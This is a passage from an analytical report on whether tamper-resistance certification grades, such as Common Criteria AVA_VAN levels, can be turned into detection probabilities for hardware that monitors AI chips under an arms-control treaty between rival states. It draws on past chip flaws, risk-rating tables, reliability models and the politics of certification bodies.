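A treaty designer should respond differently to the two kinds of failure. EUCLEAK is a reason to trust evaluations less, because laboratories looked at the relevant code and passed it. The 2025 attacks show that vendors can exclude the attacks that matter most to a treaty, but they are not evidence about the quality of evaluations. The designer can find out what a vendor excludes by reading its documents before choosing a device, but could not have found the flaw behind EUCLEAK that way.

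### Do higher grades go with fewer flaws?

Famous failures are a biased sample, so a large-scale comparison of certificates would be better evidence. Janovsky and colleagues attempted one with 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software, sec-certs, downloaded each product's public documents and extracted details such as its AVA_VAN level. It then compared product names and versions with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, a public US catalog of known flaws. They checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89 percent of the matches correct.

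Researchers found at least one recorded flaw for 88 of the active and 274 of the archived certificates. About 59 percent of the flaws became public after certification. The other 41 percent were already public, though some of the affected products may have included a fix. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were public before the laboratory finished its work.

The researchers then tested whether products with higher levels had fewer or less severe flaws. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which suits an ordinal scale because it uses only the order of the levels. It ranges from −1, when one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they always rise together.

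| Measure of assurance | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN level | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| EAL | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |

A product's AVA_VAN level therefore barely predicts how many recorded flaws it will have. It predicts their severity somewhat better, although that comparison covers only products with at least one recorded flaw. The higher levels may not be the cause of the lower severity, because products that reach them are often simpler, and simple products tend to have fewer serious flaws whether or not a laboratory examines them.

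The comparison also leaves out smartcards and similar chips, which are the certified products most like verification hardware. The researchers found only two distinct flaws recorded for this category, ROCA and a flaw in the chip of Google's Titan security key, and noted that the smartcard industry does not mainly use the database to report flaws. The omission is large, since smartcards account for 72 percent of active certificates at EAL4 or above, according to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024). We therefore can't use the correlations to judge whether level 5 chips are more secure than level 4 chips.

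The counts have errors in both directions. Many flaws never enter the database, so the true number is probably higher. But the software also counts flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory never evaluated. One certified network camera, for example, was evaluated on the assumption that nobody could connect a malicious device to its local network.

The same project produced firmer evidence about shared components. Janovsky and colleagues mapped references among 5,394 certified products and found that 62 percent of smartcards reuse a component from another certified product or share one with it. The most heavily used product was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, which 77 other certified products depended on directly or indirectly. The ten most heavily used products together affected 196 others.

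Two devices from different manufacturers, with different certificates, may contain the same chip or library, so treaty designers can't assume that they are independent layers of verification.

### The missing failure rate

We can't use these cases to calculate a failure rate, such as the share of level 5 devices that a capable attacker can defeat, because the public record doesn't contain the necessary numbers. Researchers usually publish their successful attacks, but states and criminals have good reasons to hide theirs. Most failed attempts also go unreported, so we don't know how many devices withstood a serious attack.

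The same public record could fit very different failure rates, depending on the unknown numbers. Suppose researchers have publicly broken 5 of 100 certified designs. If only 10 designs ever faced a serious attempt, half of those were broken. If all 100 did, the rate is 5 percent. If states secretly broke another 40, it is 45 percent.

The roughly 80 evaluations that missed the EUCLEAK flaw don't tell us how often laboratories miss flaws either. They covered versions of the same library and could reuse earlier results, so they are closer to one mistake repeated many times than to 80 separate mistakes. When a laboratory does catch a flaw, the vendor can fix it before the certificate is issued, so we rarely hear about it, and a list of flaws found after certification consists almost entirely of the laboratories' misses.

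Given these cases, a designer should assume that a state has a real chance of finding a cheap attack on a level 5 device, though nobody can reliably estimate that chance. University groups and a small company found most of the flaws, typically with cheap equipment and without inside information. An intelligence agency could do at least as well, and could study a device for years in secret.

We learn less from these cases about sealed enclosures. ROCA and TPM-Fail did not require opening anything, and the attack on the IBM 4758 bypassed its enclosure. EUCLEAK required opening the YubiKey's plastic case but not the package around the chip. Only the PIN terminals' physical tamper protection failed, and it was much weaker than a Level 4 device's. The best enclosures may be excellent, but they would not have stopped most of these attacks.

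Secrecy may also have delayed the discovery of flaws. Nemec and colleagues complain that certification "rewards" secret designs with extra points. They argue that secrecy keeps out some attackers, but also researchers who might find a flaw before manufacturers have sold millions of devices. Requiring public designs in a treaty would lower the devices' scores but let every party's experts look for flaws.

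### The defenders' reply

Patel (2026), drawing on experience as an evaluator, explains in *SoK* that a certificate confirms only that a laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target. It does not guarantee that the product is free of flaws, and it does not cover later versions. Defenders of certification can therefore argue that critics expect too much of it, and that a laboratory has done its job if the device resists the attacks that experts knew about at the time.

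The laboratories that missed EUCLEAK can reasonably argue that the attack was new. To Roche's knowledge, nobody had previously shown that an implementation of the algorithm, a standard method for inverting numbers, could leak secrets in this way, and researchers had described it as safe as recently as 2020. But Roche became suspicious because the operation took a different amount of time on each run, a well-known warning sign that evaluators could also have followed up. The same defense does not work for the PIN terminals, because the 2008 attack on them used paperclips rather than new technology.

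Defenders can also point out that certified smartcards have served their purpose well. A bank card only has to make fraud unprofitable for a thief who obtains a few cards, and a bank can cancel a stolen card. Roche strongly encourages people to keep using vulnerable devices instead of switching to products without a secure chip. The attack requires physical access, expensive equipment, technical skill and new measurements for every secret key, so phishing is a much greater danger to most owners.

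This record is good evidence that the grades work for banks. It is weaker evidence for treaties, because a host state is a far stronger attacker than a card thief and has more to gain. The parties might also find it hard to respond after a flaw became public. Infineon had a working fix for EUCLEAK by July 2024, but owners of most affected chips cannot install it, so those devices will stay vulnerable until somebody replaces them.

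## Turning a grade into a detection probability

Nobody has a failure rate for certified devices, so a treaty designer would have to find another way to turn a grade into a detection probability. Engineers in other fields have tried several methods. Car and telecommunications engineers look up the likelihood of an attack in a table, reliability researchers model how much effort a breach takes, and nuclear security analysts calculate whether guards will arrive in time. Each method needs information that a grade doesn't contain, but a grade can improve the designer's estimate.

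### Looking up a likelihood

EVITA, an EU research project on the security of car electronics, needed probabilities for its risk analysis but had only attack potential scores. Ruddle, Ward and colleagues (2009), in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, gave each band a number from 1 to 5 for the "relative likelihood of attack". The automotive standard ISO/SAE 21434 rates the feasibility of an attack instead:

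| Points | Attack potential required | EVITA attack probability | ISO/SAE 21434 feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 5 | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 4 | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | 2 | Low |
| 25 and above | Beyond High | 1 | Very low |

EVITA's numbers are ranks, so a 4 does not mean twice the probability of a 2. Ruddle and colleagues acknowledge that attack potential describes how difficult an attack is, and they convert difficulty to probability by assuming there are many possible attackers. Many people can carry out a Basic attack, so one of them probably will, whereas few can carry out a High one. In their model, any single attacker is certain to succeed if their attack potential exceeds what the system can withstand, and certain to fail otherwise.

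That reasoning fits cars, which anyone might attack, but under a treaty each site has one known attacker, the host state. If that state has the necessary potential, it doesn't matter that few others do.

The top band also groups attacks with very different scores. In EVITA's analysis, exploiting a configuration error in a roadside unit scored 26 points and installing malicious software on a car's head unit scored 41, yet both received a 1.

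EVITA also has rules for combining attacks. If an attacker has to complete several steps, the combined rank is the lowest of the individual ranks, and if any one of several attacks would do, it is the highest. These rules suit ranks, which can't be meaningfully multiplied. With real probabilities, the first rule would be correct only if the easier steps succeeded every time the hardest one did. Under that rule, adding a second layer of the same grade to a treaty's defenses would not lower the attacker's calculated chance of success. The second rule would underestimate the attacker's chance. If three independent attacks each work with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one works is 0.66, but the rule would give 0.3.

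ISO/SAE 21434 does not use the word "probability". Manufacturers combine its feasibility rating with the impact of an attack to decide how to treat a risk. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) lists two permitted alternatives to attack potential for rating feasibility, one using CVSS and one using only the attacker's route into the vehicle. A rating based on attack potential can change quickly. Breier and Hou calculate that the state of expert knowledge can move a score by up to 16 points, while the medium and low bands together span only 11.

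ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, has a more elaborate method that takes the attacker into account. In its threat analysis method TS 102 165-1, ETSI (2025) first combines the attacker's motivation and capability into a threat level, then looks up the likelihood of an attack:

| Threat level | Basic attack | Enhanced-Basic attack | Moderate attack | High attack | Beyond High attack |
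|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Possible | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Low | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Moderate | Very likely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Severe | Very likely | Very likely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Critical | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | Likely | Possible |

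A device at AVA_VAN level 5, whose easiest known attack is Beyond High, could get any of three answers from the last column. A committed host state with formidable capabilities counts as a critical threat, so the answer is "possible". ETSI says that a highly motivated and capable attacker, such as a nation state with a cyber division, will be able to succeed even against this rating. But it also defines "possible" as meaning that the technical requirements are not high, which doesn't fit an attack of 25 points or more well. The labels have no percentages attached.

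To use the table, an analyst needs the device's score and a judgment about the attacker's motivation. ETSI concedes that there is no probabilistic way to determine the role of motivation.

ETSI also limits the method's use for long-lived systems. Let X be how long the system must stay secure, Y how long it would take to replace its protection, T how long people would take to trust the replacement, and Z how long it would take to break the current protection. If X + Y + T > Z, ETSI classes the risk as critical and no longer applies the Common Criteria scores. Suppose a treaty must rely on a monitoring processor for five years, replacing it would take three years, and the parties would take another year to trust the replacement. The scores would then apply only if the host state needed at least nine years to break the current processor's protection.

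### Likelihood of attack and likelihood of detection

Even a perfect table of this kind would estimate how likely somebody is to attack the device, while a treaty designer needs to know how likely the other parties are to notice a violation. Suppose one host state has a 1 percent chance of cheating in a given year and another has a 50 percent chance, and that inspectors would catch either of them nine times out of ten. The detection probability is 0.9 in both cases, even though the second state is 50 times as likely to cheat.

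A state that expects to get caught is less likely to cheat. In ETSI's description, the consequences of being linked to an attack may be enough to deter a weakly motivated attacker. An analyst would therefore need some idea of the detection probability before choosing the right motivation level for a host state.

Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, argues that analysts can compute security risk from a probability of attack but that the result is probably not useful for managing risk, partly because such probabilities contain hidden dependencies. The Common Criteria avoid this problem by not estimating risk. Malacario and colleagues point out that the standard uses attack potential instead and assumes that every successful attack has the maximum impact.

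### Modeling the effort until a breach

Reliability engineers describe a machine by the probability that it will run for a given time without failing. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed doing the same for security, with the attacker's effort in place of time. If E is the effort an attacker needs for the next breach, the probability that the system survives an effort of e is

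R(e) = P(E > e)

This is much closer to what a treaty designer needs. With R(e) for a monitoring processor and an estimate of the host state's budget, the designer could read off the probability that the device would withstand attack. Littlewood and colleagues were responding to the security levels in the Orange Book, a US Defense Department scheme of the time. They argued that such levels describe the safeguards built into a system and can't be used to infer how it will behave under attack.

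The simplest form of R(e) is the exponential exp(−λe), where λ is a constant rate of breaches per unit of effort. An attacker who has failed for a year is then no closer to success than on the first day, and a thousand small attempts are as dangerous as one large attempt with the same total effort.

Littlewood and colleagues gave reasons to doubt both implications. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which should lower the rate as those ideas run out, but they also learn from their failures, which should raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel out, but only experiments could show whether they do. Some systems might also survive unlimited effort, in which case R(e) would never fall to zero.

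The first experiments used students. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot in which final-year computer engineering students attacked a university network of 22 Sun workstations. The researchers planned for 10 to 15 attackers and chose people with a strong interest in computers. All had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations, but not to the central file server. The researchers planted no flaws, recorded the attackers' activity, and had them report what they did and why.

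Effort was supposed to combine skill, experience, time, money and other resources. The researchers did not know how to put a number on expertise, so they chose attackers with similar levels of it.

*Security intrusion process* (1997) reports on an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system under continuous recording. From such experiments, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, concluded that attackers go through three phases:

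| Phase | Expected chance of success |
|---|---|
| Learning | Small |
| Standard attacks | Considerably higher |
| Innovative attacks | Small |

In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, which suggests that reliability methods might work for security too. But this result comes from students using standard attacks on an ordinary network. A state attacking a well-designed monitoring processor would probably exhaust the standard attacks without success and have to invent new ones, a phase the exponential result doesn't cover.

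To fit such a model to verification hardware, researchers would need many breaches of similar devices, a record of the effort behind each one, and attackers comparable to a state. Littlewood and colleagues expected enough breaches only from systems with modest security. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) proposes a model that needs less data. It uses a component's known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill to estimate the expected time until the attacker compromises the component. A newly certified monitoring processor might have no known vulnerabilities to enter into the model, and the danger would come from the unknown ones.

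A system's owner may also miss some breaches. Littlewood and colleagues distinguish the views of the owner, the attacker and an all-seeing observer they call "God". Larger data sets do not solve this problem. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) used almost three years of intrusion data from more than 260,000 computers, but the data included only detected intrusions, and a treaty designer worries most about undetected ones.

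### Delay, detection and response

Since the 1970s, nuclear facilities have used a method that treats resistance and detection as separate inputs. Bennett (1977) introduced it in *EASI* as the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a calculation simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. It gives the probability of interruption, which Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines as the probability that guards arrive before the intruders finish their task.

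For a single sensor, the probability of interruption is the product of three terms:

P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(response in time)

*EASI Model*, a textbook appendix, explains that the first two terms together give the probability of an alarm. The third is the probability that the intruders' remaining work takes longer than the guards' journey. In an invented example, a sensor detects intruders with probability 0.9 and the alarm gets through with probability 0.95. The intruders then need an average of 10 minutes to finish and the guards an average of 7 to arrive, each with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If both times follow a normal distribution, the guards arrive in time with probability 0.86, and the probability of interruption is about 0.73.

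If P(detection) is zero, the result is zero however long the intruders need, because strong walls help only once somebody knows the intruders are there. Similarly, a monitoring processor that takes two months to defeat adds nothing to the result if nobody notices the attack in that time.

The method needs a detection probability, an average delay and its standard deviation for every step of the intruders' path, and the response time. Trainees doing the exercises in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) enter these figures to find the facility's most vulnerable path and the critical detection point, which is the last point at which an alarm would still leave the guards enough time to respond. Good delay figures are not easy to get even for fences and doors. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues were still working on a statistical basis for them in *Development of a Statistically Based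 Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (2013), 36 years after Bennett's paper.

Elapsed time is one factor in a Common Criteria score, but it can't be used as the delay in EASI, which counts only the time that remains after an alarm. In the invented attack on the sealed monitoring processor, the specialists could spend most of their two months building a rig and practicing elsewhere, and then need perhaps an afternoon with the installed device.

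The response also works differently under a treaty. Guards who arrive within minutes would probably work for the host state, and foreign inspectors might need weeks to get access. EASI would count the inspectors' late arrival as a failure, but a late inspection can still be useful to a treaty if they find proof of tampering. A designer could change the deadline for the response from "before the intruders finish" to "before the traces disappear" or "before the training run ends", but would then need data on how quickly a host state can remove traces or complete a run.

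### An illustration

A simple formula shows how the grade and the detection probability are related. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an established method. Call a way of disabling or deceiving a layer of verification without the other parties noticing an undetected defeat, and define:

- F: the chance that the host state finds an undetected defeat within its budget
- d0: the layer's detection probability if the host state has not found one
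- d1: the layer's detection probability if it has

If the host state cheats in either case, the layer's overall detection probability is

d = (1 − F)d0 + F·d1

Suppose d0 is 0.9 and d1 is 0.05, where d1 is above zero because even a good technique sometimes fails. If F is 0.1, the layer's detection probability is 0.815. If F is 0.8, it is 0.22. A treaty with three such layers that fail independently would detect a violation with probability 0.994 in the first case and 0.525 in the second.

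The same grade is compatible with both values of F, partly because F depends on the host state's budget. Suppose the effort needed to find an undetected defeat follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 person-months. For the same certified device, F is then 0.1 if the state spends 10.5 person-months and 0.8 if it spends 161. F also depends on attacks the laboratory missed. The chips with the EUCLEAK flaw had passed level 5, but a state that knew of the flaw would have needed much less effort than the grade implied.

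The result is also quite sensitive to F. With these values of d0 and d1, an error of 0.1 in F changes the layer's detection probability by 0.085. F is the only one of the three inputs that a resistance grade provides much information about. To estimate d0 and d1, the parties would need trials in which inspectors examine both untouched and altered devices.

### A host state that waits

The formula assumes that the host state cheats whether or not it has found an undetected defeat. A cautious state would look for one first and cheat only if it succeeded. That layer would then catch it with probability d1, or 0.05 in the example, whatever the value of F. A better device would make violations rarer, because the state would find a defeat less often, but it would not make the remaining violations easier to detect.

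Searching for a defeat can be risky if failed attempts attract attention. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who has to break through n defenses. A defense that the attacker has bypassed stays broken for that attacker until somebody discovers them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure goes unnoticed with probability u, the model gives a single attacker the following chance of getting through undiscovered:

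u^(n(1−p)/p)

The exponent is the expected number of failures. With three defenses and a success rate of 0.1 per attempt, the attacker can expect 27 failures. If each failure has a 5 percent chance of attracting attention, the attacker has only about a 25 percent chance of getting through.

But a host state that owns spare devices can practice attacks on them in private. For those attempts, u is then 1, and so is the chance of finishing them undiscovered. The treaty parties might deter a cautious state more by keeping track of every spare than by raising the devices' grade.

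The state also can't be certain that its technique leaves no trace, because it doesn't know everything the inspectors check. If it is right only half the time, and an inspector catches it with probability 0.9 when it is wrong, its overall chance of getting caught rises from 0.05 to 0.475. Secret or varying inspection methods could therefore help even if they did not make the device harder to open.

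### Layers that fail together

The figures for three layers also assume that finding a defeat for one layer doesn't help with the next. That is doubtful if the layers share a supplier, a chip or a software library, as many certified products do. In the extreme case, one discovery defeats all three:

| Case | F = 0.1 | F = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.815 | 0.22 |
| Three layers, independent defeats | 0.994 | 0.525 |
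| Three layers, one discovery defeats all | 0.913 | 0.314 |
| Three layers, host state cheats only after defeating all | 0.143 | 0.143 |

When F is 0.1, a weakness shared by the layers raises the chance of escape about 14-fold, from 0.6 percent to 8.7 percent. The layers would have the same grades in both rows.

Sharing matters even more when the host state waits until it can defeat all three layers. With independent layers and an F of 0.1, the state finds all three defeats with probability 0.001. If one discovery is enough, the probability is 0.1, a hundred times higher.

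Using different suppliers would help, but they may make similar mistakes. Littlewood and colleagues call full independence "unattainable" when discussing programs written by separate teams. They also cite a theoretical result that deliberately different designs can do better than independent ones, because the conditions that defeat one design tend to be ones that another handles well. Treaty parties could apply this by choosing layers that work on different physical principles, such as a sealed processor and a power meter outside the server. Grades for the individual devices would not show how much this helped, because a laboratory evaluates one product at a time.

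### The best case for conversion

A defender of conversion can accept all of this and still argue that a grade should change a designer's estimate of F. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating probabilities in security as subjective degrees of belief that people revise when they get new evidence. They insist that this is no less scientific than counting frequencies. On this view, a designer who left the estimate unchanged after seeing a level 5 certificate would be ignoring relevant evidence.

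Suppose the designer initially thinks that a device is equally likely to be strong, with an F of 0.1, or weak, with an F of 0.8. Using the same d0 and d1 as before, the expected detection probability is 0.518. The device then goes to a laboratory that passes 90 percent of strong devices at level 5. How much the result should change the estimate depends on how many weak devices the laboratory also passes:

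| Share of weak devices that pass | Chance that a device that passes is strong | Detection probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 0.666 |
| 80% | 53% | 0.535 |

The certificate provides useful evidence in the first case but almost none in the second. Failing can be more informative than passing. If the laboratory passes only 30 percent of weak devices, a device that fails has a 12.5 percent chance of being strong, and its expected detection probability drops to 0.294.

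Nobody knows the real pass rates, but the parties could investigate them by sending laboratories devices with planted flaws. Olovsson and colleagues considered planting flaws in their target system to get more data, but decided against it for the pilot, partly because the data might be unrealistic. The same objection applies here, because a laboratory that finds every planted flaw may still miss one that no designer has thought of.

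The defender can also argue that planning doesn't require a precise figure. In the earlier example, the host state would lose four times as much from exposure as it expects to gain, so any detection probability above 0.25 was enough to deter it. In the illustration, a single layer achieves that as long as F is below about 0.76. The designer doesn't have to know whether F is 0.2 or 0.6, only that it is below that threshold, and a good grade together with a long public attempt to break the device might be enough to justify that claim.

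This is the strongest argument for using grades as rough evidence, but it applies only if the host state must decide whether to cheat before knowing if it can defeat the device. A state that waits until it has a reliable way to defeat the device faces a detection probability of 0.05 from that layer. To deter it, the loss from exposure would have to be more than 20 times the gain it expects from cheating, and a higher grade would not reduce that figure.

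## Using certificates between rival states

The parties to a treaty can use resistance grades without converting them into probabilities. They could require a minimum grade before admitting a device, test competing designs against the same attack, or ask how much the cheapest known attack costs. They would still have to trust the laboratory's results, which is difficult when the certification body is part of a rival's intelligence service.

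### What a grade can do without a probability

A minimum grade only has to separate passing devices from failing ones, so it doesn't matter that the points are unequal units. The forgotten test connector in the earlier example would disqualify a monitoring processor, however strong its enclosure was. The parties would have to agree on the Security Target first, so that the laboratory tests the protection the treaty needs. They should also keep testing devices after they pass, because a treaty that required AVA_VAN level 5 would have admitted chips with the EUCLEAK flaw.

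Most good designs would reach level 5, so the levels are too coarse to rank them. The parties could instead ask one team to try the same attack on each design and record the effort. Suppose the team cuts into design P and reads its signing key after three weeks, using up 4 units. With the same tools and information, it needs seven weeks and 12 units for design Q. Q is then harder to defeat by that attack, whatever the point values are, but P might still resist voltage glitches better. The team would also learn from the design it attacked first, so a second team should attack them in the opposite order.

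The cost of the cheapest attack known to the laboratory is an upper limit on what a host state would need to spend to defeat the device, because the state could use that attack or find a cheaper one. A low cost is therefore enough to reject a device, but a high cost doesn't prove that it is adequate.

Rival states should ask for the hours, money and units used up in an attack instead of points, with separate figures for devising the attack and repeating it. One expert could repeat the hypothetical attack on the sealed monitoring processor in one week to one month, which is a single band on the smartcard table. If a hidden training run required defeating 2,000 processors, the repetition would take between 38 and 167 person-years, unless all the processors shared one signing key, in which case the attack would not need repeating.

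### Who issues certificates and who accepts them

States sign agreements that set how far they accept one another's certificates. The widest is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Eighteen of them issue certificates, according to Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA*, and the rest only accept them. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its cybersecurity agency saw little demand and thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant.

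| Arrangement | Participants | Highest results that participants recognize |
|---|---|---|
| CCRA | 36 states, including the US but not China | EAL2, or EAL4 under a collaborative protection profile |
| SOG-IS agreement | European states | EAL4 for most products, up to EAL7 for smartcards and security boxes |
| EU scheme (EUCC) | EU members | AVA_VAN level 5 |

A collaborative protection profile is a set of requirements that an international technical community writes for one type of product. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, a CCRA certificate without one is recognized only up to EAL2, which requires resistance to Basic attackers. The SOG-IS figures come from the agencies that run the German and French schemes, in BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* and ANSSI's *International Agreements*.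 The EU scheme, in force since February 2025, builds on SOG-IS, according to the European Commission. The certification company atsec describes its arrival as the end of national schemes.

The Dutch scheme, for example, certified a secure chip from a Beijing manufacturer at EAL6, which includes AVA_VAN level 5. According to the certificate, reproduced by sec-certs, the SOG-IS agreement covers results up to EAL7, but the CCRA covers them only up to EAL2. The United States belongs only to the CCRA, so it has no obligation to accept the part of the grade above EAL2.

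The laboratory was SGS Brightsight in Delft, which also evaluated NVIDIA's virtualization software for vehicles. American and Chinese companies are therefore already willing to use the same Dutch laboratory. Their governments might be less willing in a dispute over AI chips, especially since the Netherlands has restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China.

The American certification body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), part of the National Security Agency (NSA). According to NSA's *Standards & Certifications* page, NIAP represents the United States in the CCRA and oversees evaluations of commercial products for national security systems. NIAP requires exact conformance with a protection profile it has approved, according to atsec, and the profile has to cover the main purpose for which the vendor markets the product. Somebody would therefore have to write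 a profile for verification hardware before a vendor could ask NIAP to certify a monitoring processor at level 5.

China is outside the CCRA but uses the same criteria. Code of China, which sells translations of Chinese standards, describes the 2024 national standard as identical to the 2022 edition of the international one. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) offers evaluations of chips, smartcards and other products from EAL1 to EAL7. It advertises its work as internationally recognized, but the CCRA doesn't require any state to accept it. The United States and China could therefore grade the same device by the same rules without either having to accept the other's result at any level.

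Rival states could make their own agreement to recognize each other's certificates. France and Germany did so in March 2022 for fixed-time evaluations, in which the laboratory has a set amount of time to examine the product (ANSSI, *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates*, 2022). A fixed time would also make comparisons between competing designs fairer. But France and Germany are allies, so their agreement is not evidence that rivals would trust each other's laboratories.

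### Why a rival might not believe the certificate

Buyers can usually read the Security Target and a short certification report. The laboratory's detailed technical report, which explains each score and lists residual vulnerabilities, stays confidential. Publishing the list would help attackers, but without the report a rival can't check whether the laboratory missed an obvious attack or gave a generous score.

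The certification body sees the report, and several certification bodies are close to intelligence agencies. Canada's is part of the Communications Security Establishment, which collects signals intelligence, and Spain's is part of the national intelligence service. China's CNITSEC is a bureau of the Ministry of State Security. Kozy (2022) told a US commission that the bureau's role in finding software vulnerabilities is one of the ministry's advantages, because it provides "better exploits and tooling". The security company Recorded Future warned that China's power to review foreign technology could let the ministry find flaws and use them in its operations. China could object for the same reason to an evaluation overseen by the NSA.

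These suspicions are especially serious under a treaty. If both states install the same monitoring processor and one state's security agency certifies it, that agency receives a list of attacks that work on a device monitoring its own state. Certification could therefore help that state cheat.

The state that relies on a device wants an evaluation to find every weakness, while the host state benefits from any weakness that only it knows about. The host state's approval is therefore no evidence that the device resists tampering. But the host state's laboratory has a strong incentive to check whether the device leaks secrets from the host's data centers.

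The relying state could judge resistance to tampering while the host state looks for leaks, so neither would have to believe the other's grade. This works best if each state relies on a different design. With a shared design, a state that finds a flaw has to choose between reporting it, which makes it harder for the rival to cheat, and keeping it for its own use.

### The openness dilemma

Neither state is likely to accept a device that it can't inspect, but letting a rival see the design lowers the device's score. On the general table, an attack gets 11 points if it requires critical knowledge of the device, and 0 if the design is public. If the easiest known attack on a device scored 30 points, including those 11, publishing the design would reduce the score to 19, and the same hardware would go from passing level 5 to failing level 4.

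One reply is that these 11 points for design secrecy never represented much protection against a state, which has other ways to get the design, so publishing it corrects an inflated score. But secrecy still has some value, because reverse engineering can take a state months and use up units that inspectors have counted.

Another reply is that open review may remove flaws before anyone installs the device. Researchers might have found ROCA years earlier if Infineon had published its library's code. But publication only helps if skilled people examine the design and report what they find. A host state's experts would also examine it, and they would not report flaws they could exploit.

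Publishing a design also doesn't prove that a particular chip matches it. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to check a scan of a chip's layout against the code that describes the intended circuit. They also call for highly vetted open-source designs for the chip's security features. Inspectors would need both, because even a perfect public design doesn't rule out a backdoor added at the factory.

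Manufacturers can reduce the dilemma by moving the secret from the design to the individual unit. They could publish how a detection mesh works but randomly vary the path of its conductors in each unit. An attacker who knew the design would still have to map each mesh. The laboratory could then give 0 points for knowledge of the device and count the mapping under time and equipment. A host state would find it harder to get around those requirements by stealing documents.

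### An evaluation adapted to host states

The parties could keep the Common Criteria's factors and documents but change the conditions of the test. No existing scheme offers the following version:

| | Ordinary level 5 evaluation | Adapted evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | One licensed laboratory | Laboratories from both sides |
| Knowledge of the device | Up to 11 points | Everyone has the full design, so no points |
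| Access | Up to 10 points | Unlimited access to plenty of units, so no points |
| Time | Points stop rising after six months | Work continues for years, with no upper limit on the effort recorded |
| Success | The attack breaks a claimed protection | It does so and the agreed inspection misses it |
| Result | Pass or fail | Effort for each attack, and how often inspectors missed it |
| Validity | Usually five years | One year, or until someone finds a serious flaw |

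The condition that an attack must go unnoticed follows the covert adversary model, in which the attacker is willing to cheat but not to get caught. To measure how often attacks go unnoticed, the organizers could mix altered units with untouched ones and ask inspectors to identify the altered units without knowing how many there were. If inspectors caught 45 of 50 altered units, the 95 percent confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 78 to 97 percent. This would give a probability of detection, though a rough one that applies only to the attacks in the trial. The untouched units would show how often inspectors raise false alarms.

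A test that lasts years conflicts with Cankaya's aim of deploying verification within weeks or months. The laboratories could issue a provisional rating after a few months and continue their attacks while the devices are in use. If the laboratories found a working attack, the parties would need spare devices of another design, or an agreed period of closer inspection, until they could replace the vulnerable devices.

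How long an attack can take and still be useful depends on the system around the device. ENISA gives the example of an online system that cancels a lost card's individual key within days, which makes an attack that takes a week impractical. An attack on a key shared across the whole system may be worth a year's work. Treaty parties could apply the same reasoning to the processors used for monitoring. If inspectors replaced every unit twice a year, an attack that took eight months per unit would be useless, although the host state could spend as long as it liked looking for a faster one.

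Ratings need an expiry date because attackers improve. Certificates once had no end date, and SOG-IS's *Certificate validity* explains that buyers therefore could not tell whether a product was still suitable after attackers' know-how had changed. Since June 2019, the CCRA has moved certificates to an archive after five years, which is a long time when AI is making some attacks much faster to develop.

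Under a 2025 amendment to the EU scheme, manufacturers can make minor changes to a certified product without a new evaluation of its security functions, according to the European Commission. A treaty would need its own definition of "minor", because a small firmware change could alter which workloads a monitoring processor accepts, and a state that relied on the device would then want to retest it.

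The most serious weakness of a joint evaluation is that each side has a reason to withhold its best techniques, since using them would reveal them to a rival. The published effort might therefore reflect only the attacks that both sides were willing to show. The parties could partly solve this by letting the relying state test devices in private and reject a design without explaining why, which would reveal that it had found something but not the method. A state could abuse this veto to delay the agreement, so the treaty might limit how often each side could use it.

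### Designs that don't depend on the enclosure

An agreement most needs a reliable grade when its main barrier is a sealed device. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor is such a device, since its certificates are only as reliable as its enclosure. An important advantage of their design is that, once installed, the devices can check many accelerators without foreign personnel constantly watching the servers.

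Cankaya starts from the opposite assumption, that tamper-evident seals and signing keys may fail. The relying state treats any processor it did not make and assemble domestically as untrusted, even after inspection. Ideally, each network tap contains several minimal devices from different supply chains that hash the same server traffic, so a disagreement between them exposes a fault or an attack. The host state can't cheat by switching off its rival's device, because the hashes would stop arriving. It would have to make that device produce false hashes that pass later checks.

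The host state also gets a copy of everything the tap sends out and can recalculate the hashes to check that they contain no stolen data. Neither side has to certify the other's chips. However, the host state's own device does nothing to stop the host state from cheating, so only devices made by the rival or a third party count as protection against that.

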